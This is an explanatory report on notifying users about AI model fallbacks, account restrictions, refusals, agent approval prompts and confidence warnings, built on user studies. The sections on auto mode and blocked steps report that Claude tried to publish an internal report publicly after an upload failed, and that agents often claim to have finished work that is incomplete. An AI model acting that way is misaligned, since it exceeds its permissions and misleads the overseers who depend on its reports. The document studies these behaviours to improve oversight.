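No company will have a figure for every request. When there is none, "We haven't compared the two models on this kind of task" is better than a vague assurance. Sometimes a figure exists even for blocked work. For example, Anthropic reported 84–93% for Mythos and 79–88% for Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, which Fable 5's cyber filter blocks.

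These statements also go out of date quickly. Fable 5.2 now falls back to Opus 5 for biology and frontier model development, and to Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The June scores for Fable 5 don't describe any of those switches exactly.

### Limits on a whole account

Some limits apply to a whole account and aren't triggered by a flagged request. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, what times of day it is active and what age the user has given. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT adds protections that reduce exposure to content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent role play. OpenAI also defaults to these protections when it isn't confident about someone's age, so some adults will get the version meant for teenagers.

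Suppose one of those adults is a novelist who asks for a violent scene and gets a refusal. If the notice is only "I can't help with that," the novelist may waste time rewording the request, because the limit comes from the account. A better notice would be: "Your account has under-18 protections because our system estimated your age. If it's wrong, you can confirm your age in Settings."

OpenAI lets users check in their account settings whether the protections apply to them. Adults can remove the protections by confirming their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification company. This is a much better way to correct a mistake than a feedback button, since a successful check restores access. But the user has to give a face image to a company they may never have heard of, and the notice should mention this before they start. The notice needn't list the signals behind the age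 estimate, because the list would help teenagers avoid the protections and adults don't need it to prove their age.

If an employer's workspace administrator has imposed Lockdown Mode, the notice should tell the user to ask the administrator, because neither rewording the request nor proving their identity will lift the restriction.

### What scope statements do

A company could instead explain a system's weaknesses once, before anyone uses it. A scope statement like this takes little effort to write, but there is little evidence that it improves people's judgment. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK the output of an AI system that assessed skin lesions for cancer. Each person got one of five introductions. The first had no examples, the second had examples of confident predictions, the third had examples of unconfident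 ones, and the fourth had both. The fifth also had both, and explained that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the prediction in each of 15 cases and how accurate they thought it was.

Only the introduction with the limitation made a fairly reliable difference, and only to the ratings of individual cases. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no clear effect after the researchers accounted for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI. When the researchers compared trust in individual cases with six measures of the AI's performance, the limitation group differed significantly from the group with no examples on three of them. It did not reliably differ from the group that saw both kinds of example, so the sentence about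 limitations may not have caused the difference.

Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But part of this difference comes from how the gap is calculated. Most of the performance measures depend on the set, so the gap would differ between sets even if everyone gave identical trust ratings. In the raw trust ratings, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%. The introductions had a small effect, but it is less clear that the cases had a much larger one.

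The participants never learned whether the AI had been right, which may be why their calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases. They also didn't have to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the study measured their trust in the AI but not their reliance on it.

Telling people about the system's weaknesses case by case looks more promising. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people in the US to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. A control group had no AI, and the other groups had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second model to find where the first tended to make mistakes. One group saw, beside each suggestion, the first model's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar individuals. The other groups with AI help saw the suggestion alone, after an introduction that gave the first model's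 overall accuracy, or with that model's confidence.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Suggestion alone | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |
| Suggestion and confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people who had no AI. The general statement that the model was right 80% of the time, which is closest to an ordinary scope statement, hardly helped. People who were shown the model's accuracy for similar individuals got about one more answer in 40 right than people who saw the suggestion alone.

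That gain came mainly from people accepting more of the AI's right answers, and there is no good evidence that they accepted fewer wrong ones overall. When the AI was right, people who saw its accuracy for similar individuals had about 2.2 times the odds of following it, compared with people who saw only the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, their odds of following it were about 45% lower if the accuracy shown was suitably low, but about 88% higher if it was high. Behzad and colleagues had divided the AI's eight errors equally between these two situations, and over all eight the difference was not statistically significant.

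The same could happen with notices. If users see warnings on some answers, they may check the others less, which does harm when the system has missed a weakness. Designers who add task-specific warnings should therefore test answers without warnings as well as those with them.

The study only partly applies to written notices. The researchers worried that a full account of the model's weaknesses would overwhelm people, so participants saw a percentage and no description of where the model went wrong. The study therefore supports putting a task-specific figure in a notice, but it doesn't show whether a description such as "weaker at long research problems" would work as well. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, and chatbot users rarely get that feedback.

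### What refusal studies measured

Research on refusals has mostly measured how people feel about them. *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared a brief refusal that gave no reason with factual, opinionated and diverting ones. A diverting refusal steers the user toward something else. One of the paper's two studies covered technical limitations and the other policy restrictions. People found the brief refusals more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

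Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Participants responded best to partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Users' reasons for asking made almost no difference to how they perceived the reply.

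Both studies measured perceptions, which are closer to satisfaction than to reliance. Neither shows whether people used the replies well, and satisfying users can conflict with helping them rely on replies appropriately. A partial answer may please users because they don't notice how much is missing. The remedy is to admit the omission, as in OpenAI's example of the distance to the sun. A chatbot that explains how a toxin works could add, "I've left out how to make it." A diverting reply should likewise refuse before offering an alternative, or the user may mistake the alternative for what they asked for.

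Curt refusals still carry a risk, because people who find a notice insulting may stop reading notices. But a designer who picks the wording users like best hasn't yet tested whether it helps them.

### Two legal checklists

Two European laws have disclosure requirements that together cover most parts of a fallback notice, though neither was written for that purpose. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to give instructions to deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, such as social networks, to give a user a statement of reasons when they restrict the user's content or account because they consider the content illegal or against their terms.

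| Part of the notice | AI Act, Article 13 | Digital Services Act, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Changes to the system that the provider planned in advance | The type of restriction |
| Requests covered | The system's purpose, and known uses that may create risks | Where the restriction applies, if relevant |
| Reason | No equivalent | The facts, the legal or contractual ground, and any use of automation |
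| Effect on this answer | Expected accuracy, and circumstances that may change it | No equivalent |
| Duration | No equivalent for a temporary limit | Duration, if relevant |
| Next step | How to interpret the output and oversee the system | No equivalent beyond ways to seek redress |
| Contesting it | No equivalent | Internal complaints, out-of-court settlement and the courts |

The AI Act is stronger on the effect of a restriction, which companies most often leave vague. It requires disclosure of a system's accuracy and the circumstances that may change it, such as a switch to a weaker model. The Digital Services Act is stronger on the reasons for a restriction and the options for redress. Its item on whether a decision was automated is worth copying in any notice, because users who know that a classifier made the decision have less reason to feel accused.

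Article 17 has applied generally since February 17, 2024, but Article 13 doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

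Neither article clearly requires a fallback notice. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful, and the instructions under Article 13 go to the deployer, who may not pass them on to the user. Article 17 covers only hosting services, and a chatbot may count as one for some features but not others. Where it does, Article 17 would most clearly apply when the company suspends an account for breaking its terms. It fits an age estimate poorly, because OpenAI isn't accusing the user of breaking a rule. A fallback is somewhere in between, because it withdraws part of a service, but a flag from a topic classifier doesn't show that the user did anything wrong.

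Where Article 17 applies, naming only a category probably isn't enough, because the company must also give the facts it relied on. But the explanation only has to be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, so the company has some room to withhold the exact phrase that triggered a filter.

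## When and where to tell the user, and how to hand decisions back

Even a well-worded notice is little use if it arrives too late or appears where the user doesn't look. A system can tell the user about a restriction before they start, when it takes effect, continuously through an on-screen indicator, or afterwards in a record.

| Moment | Mistake it prevents | Mistake it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Choosing the system for work it isn't allowed to do | Forgetting a limit that hasn't come up yet |
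| When the limit takes effect | Taking a restricted answer for a normal one | Starting a task that the system can't finish |
| Throughout | Losing track of the current mode after a break | Overlooking a change in the indicator |
| Afterwards | Leaving a bad result uncorrected | Acting on the result before reading the record |

The pharmacologist whose question went from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5 could use information at all four moments. An advance warning would have let them pick another model, and a notice at the switch shows that the answer came from Opus. A label on screen the next morning reminds them that the chat is still on Opus, and a record shows which answers to recheck. Driving researchers tested notices at the first three moments for cars that brake or steer automatically.

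### Before use

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it behind traffic, but its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested what drivers should know about these limits beforehand. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, reports that fifty-one people drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times in six weeks, with the same cruise control. One group had read an accurate description of the system, another had read one that left out the problems, and a third had read one that added problems that never occurred.

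Trust rose steadily among drivers with the accurate description. It also rose among those who had read about imaginary problems, though it started lower. Among drivers whose description left out the real problems, trust kept falling. The drivers also had a visual side task, and the accurately informed ones did less of it when a difficult situation arose. Drivers who hadn't read about the problems cut back on it only after encountering them once.

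Admitting limits in advance therefore did not reduce trust in the long run, but drivers tended to forget problems they never met, and were less alert to them by the second drive. The same thing happened on real roads, where 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove one route ten times in two months. Beggiato recommends periodic reminders. In an AI product, tying the reminder to the task would probably work better. For example, an assistant that isn't allowed to open attachments should say so when the user asks for a summary of a thread that contains one.

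A reminder should also describe the limit, not just urge caution. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers' understanding of the system affected how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not.

### When the limit takes effect

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 students in a simulator with a car that braked automatically for obstacles. About a second before it braked, a quarter of the students heard "Car is braking", a quarter heard "Obstacle ahead", a quarter heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the rest heard nothing.

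Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Of the six driving measures, only this one differed significantly, and the difference would fall just short of significance under a strict correction for six tests. Koo and colleagues also concluded that hearing both messages made drivers more anxious, but the paper is inconsistent about which end of its scale was positive. Later studies of explanations from automated cars have had mixed results for trust. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation with four experiments, found that advance alerts eased anxiety but that too much information overwhelmed drivers.

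The message "Car is braking" made people steer worse, even though the braking function never steered. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message led drivers to feel that the car was in charge and so become passive about steering too. This resembles mode confusion, in which a person is wrong about what the system is doing or who is responsible for what.

"Obstacle ahead" also told drivers what to look for. The reason for a fallback usually doesn't give the user anything to look for, so the driving result applies better to an agent that stops and asks. If that agent says "The invoice is $400 higher than the order", the user knows what to check. "I need your approval" leaves that out, as "Car is braking" did.

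### Throughout

A constant indicator should reduce mode confusion, because the user can check the current state at any time. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested one in a simulator, with seven bars on the instrument panel that showed how uncertain the automated car was. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, reports that drivers with the bars could spend longer on other things and still took over faster than drivers without them.

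Kunze and colleagues later ran a test with 34 drivers. Half saw an animated heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog reduced the car's view of the road. Everyone did a visual search task on a tablet while the car drove. Near the end of the 20-minute trip, the system failed and signaled the driver to resume control (a takeover request), with seven seconds left before a collision. Drivers who saw the heartbeat had better calibrated trust and took over more safely. But they also reported a higher workload and did worse at the search task, so the display took up some of the attention that automation is supposed to free.

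Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2017) had pointed out in *Enhancing driving safety and user experience through unobtrusive and function-specific feedback* that drivers also have to keep glancing at an indicator to notice a change. The heartbeat display partly solved this by flashing red for half a second whenever the rate rose. A chat product can similarly show the model's name all the time and draw attention to it only when it changes.

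Someone asked to take over from a software agent may have all afternoon to respond, whereas a driver asked to take over from a car has seven seconds. But the driver can see the road, while a user returning from lunch has probably forgotten what the agent was doing. The agent's request therefore has to explain how far the task has got and what will happen if nobody answers.

### Which channel to use

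A notice can reach people through a label in the interface, the model's own words, a machine-readable field for developers, or a log. A label is best for facts that the company's servers already record, such as which model answered or whether a tool is on. The model's own words are better for follow-up questions, because a label can't explain how a missing tool affects the user's task.

Machine-readable fields let developers write notices that suit their own products, but developers can get those notices wrong. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if a developer doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, suspicious activity can make the developer's whole organization lose access to a model. One customer may then lose service because of what another customer did. It would be unfair to tell that customer "Your request was blocked for security reasons," but accurate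 to say "Our access to this model is temporarily limited." The developer could also pass on the seven-day period the guide mentions. For some organizations, the error can also arrive partway through a streamed answer and leave a fragment, as a refusal can.

A log gives users the most complete record, but few people read it. In a survey of 203 developers, only 20% logged or audited what their coding agents did (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). A log is therefore most useful as the source for a short report.

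### Why a model may be wrong about its own limits

A model writes from what it learned in training and from the text it is given, including its instructions and the conversation so far. If that text doesn't mention a limit imposed from outside, the model may produce a plausible guess when asked about it.

The text can also mislead the model. Its instructions may list a tool that an administrator has since switched off. After a fallback, the new model reads the old model's answers, which may include the old model's name, and may continue as if it had written them.

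Evidence on how accurately models report their own identity and permissions is mostly indirect. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) found that models did not reliably stick to their permitted tools, even when given an explicit list of them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) compared models' audits of their own claims about users with a separate judge's verdicts. A model's audit ranked its claims moderately well, but comparing models by their audits could be misleading. Neither study tested whether models could identify the limits that applied to them.

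The safest arrangement is for the server to produce the label and add the same fact to the model's context, for example "This conversation moved from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5 at the sixth message." The model can then answer questions about the switch, and the user doesn't need to rely on its answers.

### Agents that ask before they act

Most software agents have permission modes, which determine what they may do without asking. The coding agent in OpenAI's February 2026 system card runs commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network access by default. If a command fails, the user can approve running it outside the sandbox. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with modes called "approve" and "autopilot". In approve mode, the agent reads logs and edits files in the user's project freely, but must ask before changing other files or submitting a workflow.

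These rules are sensible, but their name is slightly misleading because a user could easily assume that nothing changes in "approve" mode without their approval. A short description such as "Edits your project freely, asks before anything else" would prevent this.

Mode confusion can also arise when a system gains autonomy. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people who hadn't chosen a default would receive a notice in the product. Anyone who dismisses the notice without reading it may still believe the agent will ask before acting.

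Designers also have to decide when the agent should ask. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted the agent to ask when their instructions were unclear, and 65% wanted it to ask before changing critical, production or security-related code. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks in which one early mistake can ruin everything after it. Its model places checks so as to minimize the expected total time. In a study, 48 people supervised agents both with those checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

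A calculation shows why a few checks may be enough. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 3% chance of going wrong, and the user must redo everything from the first mistake onward. With one check at the end, the user redoes about 5.2 steps on average. Adding a check halfway reduces this to 3.0, and checking after every step reduces it to 0.6 (ignoring new mistakes during the redo). The first extra check saves 2.2 steps, and the next 18 together save only 2.4. The calculation covers only steps that someone can redo, so an agent still has to ask before it sends an email or permanently deletes a file.

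### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 article put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably fine, so these rates don't prove that people aren't reading them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything they see.

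Better evidence comes from an experiment in the August article. In a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A drop that large is hard to dismiss, even though the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval.

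People did much better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. The prompts were few and in plain language, which probably helped. More than a third of the actions were also excessive, so participants had reason to pay attention more often than real users usually do.

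Seeing fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful with each one. One group in the study set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, fewer than people asked to approve every action, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, although Yan didn't test that explanation.

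People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new Claude Code users to over 40% among those with 750 or more sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Part of the shift may be users changing a default that required them to approve every action, according to the study's text in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users seem to move from approving steps to watching and stepping in, so they need a clear view of what the agent is doing more than another prompt.

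Surveys also suggest that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review prompts carefully. Wu and colleagues found that, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% for other developers, which isn't a significant difference. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavier use didn't explain the gap, but the survey can't show what caused it. These results give no reason to expect a general warning about agents to make people read prompts.

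### What an approval request should show

Many approval prompts give the user little basis for judging the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products showed only "Allow this action?" with no context. Others show a raw command, which can be just as uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The same paper examined 290 reports of incidents with agents, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both.

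A good request therefore describes the action's effect and whether the user can undo it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. They also recommend separating two kinds of refusal, because a single "Deny" button doesn't distinguish users who want the agent to try something similar from those who want it to drop the whole approach.

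Of the practitioners who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the most important fact should come first, where someone who skims will see it.

### Reporting blocked steps

An agent may also run into a limit without telling the user. In auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and usually looks for a safer route. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. So the agent could finish a task after as many as 19 scattered blocks, and the user might never learn that it had changed course. If the agent reaches either threshold while running without an interface, Anthropic ends the process because there is nobody to ask.

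While the agent works, it is reasonable not to notify the user of every block, because the notices would bring back the interruptions that auto mode removes. But the closing report should list what the system blocked, what the agent did instead and what remains undone. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it and asked the user what to do. A user told only that the upload failed would not know that Claude had tried to make the report public.

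The list should come from the log, since agents' own summaries can be wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

### An email agent that must now ask

Suppose a property manager has an AI agent that answers tenants' emails and has been sending the replies by itself. The employer's administrator now requires approval for every message. When the manager next opens the product, the interface shows this notice:

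> The email agent now needs your approval before it sends anything. Your administrator made this change. The agent can still read, sort and draft. Two replies it had scheduled for this afternoon are waiting for your approval.

The last two sentences matter most, because the manager may assume the scheduled replies will still go out. A status line reading "Sending: asks first" stays on screen beside the agent's name afterwards.

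An approval request could look like this, with the full draft underneath:

> Should I send this reply to Dana Ortiz, a tenant? It promises a plumber on Tuesday between 9 and 11, but the plumber hasn't confirmed. Dana asked for an answer by 5 p.m. today. You can't recall the email once it is sent.

The buttons are "Send", "Edit", "Don't send this draft" and "I'll handle Dana's request myself". The mail system should supply the recipient's address and any attachments, because the agent might describe them wrongly.

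At the end of the day, the manager gets a report built from the log:

> The agent wrote 40 drafts. You approved 34, including 4 that you edited, and declined 3. Two are still waiting for your decision, and both tenants expect an answer tomorrow. The mail system blocked one draft that contained a tenant's bank details. The log contains no other attempt to send them.

If the agent drafts 40 emails a day and asks about each one, the manager gets a prompt every 12 minutes in an eight-hour day. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action took about 8 seconds per prompt (142 seconds for 18). At that speed, 40 prompts would take about five minutes. Reading 40 emails of 100 words each would take about 17 minutes at a typical 240 words a minute, so a manager who finishes in five isn't reading the drafts.

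The agent could instead ask the user immediately about urgent or risky drafts, say 8 a day, and collect the rest for review at noon and 4 p.m.

| Design | Prompts per day | Minutes to read every draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about each draft | 40 | 17 |
| Ask about 8, review 32 in two batches | 10 | 17 |
| The same, but 16 routine confirmations go out without approval | 10 | 10 |

Batching cuts interruptions by three quarters but leaves the user with the same amount to read. Only the last design reduces the reading, and it works only if the administrator allows an exception.

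Batches also make it tempting to approve 16 drafts with one click. If one draft in 100 contains a serious mistake, the manager will see one only about every two and a half days and will probably start to skim. Drafts that involve money, attachments or new recipients should therefore stay out of the batches, even when they aren't urgent.

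## How warnings and confidence statements change reliance

Many notices also warn the user that an answer may be wrong. A good warning leads people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. How well a warning does this depends partly on how much information it gives about the specific answer.

| Message | Example | What the user learns about this answer |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes." | Nothing, since it appears on every answer |
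| Stated accuracy | "Right 80% of the time in our tests" | The average risk of error |
| Case-specific warning | "Opus 5 is weaker at questions like this." | That this answer is riskier than most, if the warning appears in the right places |
| Numerical confidence | "60% confident" | An estimate of the chance that this answer is right |
| Verbal uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but it seems..." | A rougher estimate, which readers interpret differently |

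Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time, and a warning appears on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, 12 wrong ones and 8 right ones have the warning, so a user who sees it should estimate a 60% chance of error. Of the 80 answers without the warning, 8 are wrong, so the chance of error is 10%. A disclaimer on all 100 answers, or a warning that appears at random, leaves the chance at 20%.

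A message with no information about the answer can still help if it prompts the user to check.

### Hedges that send people to check

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and all but one group also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some of them, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

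| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Only first-person hedges led to a significant improvement over unhedged answers. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right. The improvement probably came from people checking the answers more often. They reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23.0% of answers without one.

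Random hedges also have a downside, which depends on how good the AI is. The next table shows how often people in the two hedge groups reached the correct answer.

| Type of hedge | AI right: no hedge | AI right: hedge | AI wrong: no hedge | AI wrong: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

With first-person hedges, people did 8.4 points better when the AI was wrong and 3.0 points worse when it was right. These effects cancel out if the AI is right about 74% of the time (8.4/(8.4 + 3.0)). For impersonal hedges, they cancel out at about 57%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, an impersonal hedge on every answer would lower the user's score from about 89% to about 80%.

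These break-even points are rough, because they rest on an exploratory analysis and people may react differently to an AI they know to be good. But a better system gives fewer wrong answers that a hedge could stop people from accepting, and more right answers that it could lead them to reject. Hedging every answer therefore becomes a worse policy as models improve, unless accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful than rejecting a right one.

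Users can also mistake a hedge for a restriction. Most participants thought the AI had hedged because it couldn't answer the question properly, but a few thought its makers wanted to avoid liability or had restricted it from giving medical advice. If a system is both restricted and unsure, it should state the two separately, for example: "I'm not allowed to recommend a dose. I'm also not sure these two drugs are safe together."

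### Disclaimers and highlighted words

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a standing disclaimer with more elaborate warnings. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT (the US law school admission test) and to estimate the contents of jars in two photos. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the model GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

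One group of participants saw only the advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the advice with its less certain words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth saw the model's reasoning without the final answer. The table shows overreliance and underreliance calculated from the results on the logic questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

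| Form of the advice | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| Without the final answer | 37% | 42% |

Warnings fail mainly by reducing reliance on good advice as well as bad. In the highlighting results, people followed significantly less of the wrong advice but also seem to have followed less of the right advice, although that difference could be chance. The jar task gives firmer evidence that highlighting reduces reliance on good advice. When the AI's number was better than people's own estimate, the share who moved all or nearly all the way to it fell from 47% to 30% with highlighting. When the AI's number was no better, the share fell from 32% to 23%.

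The highlighting may have failed because it marked words that the model had given a low probability. A word can have a low probability because other words could state the same fact, so a red word isn't necessarily a doubtful claim.

The disclaimer did better on the logic questions, which is surprising because it contained no information about the answer. It may have prompted people to reread the reasoning, but they spent little extra time on the advice. The result may also be due to chance, since there were only two logic questions and the disclaimer did not clearly improve the balance between good and bad advice on the jars. This is weak evidence for putting a disclaimer on every answer.

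### Confidence scores that match and mislead

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that 70% of the answers marked 70% are right. To be useful, the score must also discriminate, meaning it must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right 70% of the time could show 70% on every answer and be calibrated, but the user would learn only the AI's overall accuracy.

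*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to AI advice when its stated confidence is accurate or misleading. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label was accurate, with high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. On seven it was misleading, with the labels reversed, and on the other five it was medium.

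Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. People often kept a wrong answer when the AI offered the right one with low confidence. They were also more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI offered a wrong one with high confidence.

The 18-point gap suggests that people pay close attention to confidence labels, but it exaggerates what a real system could gain, because no real confidence score matches the outcome every time. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. Since all the advice had a label, the study doesn't show whether people would have done better without labels.

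A company might leave an unreliable score in place and warn users about it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two experiments of 126 people each. Participants judged whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

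In the first experiment, participants got no help in judging the scores. In the second, the researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during ten practice photos. Everyone then judged 30 more photos without feedback.

| AI's average confidence | Advice followed: no help | Advice followed: help | Gain in accuracy: no help | Gain in accuracy: help |
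|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 44.9% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57.0% | 58.8% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 46.1% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The help raised the share of people who recognized that the AI was underconfident from 29% to 76%, and the share who recognized that it was overconfident from 26% to 74%. But recognizing the problem didn't lead to significantly better decisions.

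Participants who were told that their AI was underconfident followed it only slightly more than participants who weren't told, although they should have followed it more because it was better than it sounded. The difference could be due to chance, and they still followed the AI much less than people whose AI had accurate confidence scores. They also trusted its predictions less than participants who weren't told. Learning that the AI was overconfident had a large effect, but people overcorrected. They followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, and their gain in accuracy hardly changed.

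The statement alone may not be responsible, because the researchers compared people with and without help across two separate experiments, and the help combined the statement with feedback. The statement's wording may also have contributed, since its examples described a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy when the real gap was 10 points. Still, a company that knows its scores are 10 points too high should correct them before displaying them. Users seem to be bad at making the correction themselves, and being told the scores are too high may lead them to distrust everything else.

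### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A language model's internal probabilities can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but users don't see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75–78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59–60%.

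A second set of experiments varied the stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the answer. People adjusted their estimates to the wording, but they also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and least in answers that gave only the choice and the stated confidence. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. So a brief hedge at the top of a long, fluent answer may have less effect than the same hedge by itself.

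Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They usually agreed with the AI, and when they overrode it they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Most lacked the expertise to answer by themselves, and knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who can't find a better one. A warning should therefore come with a way to check the answer, such as a source, a test or a person to ask.

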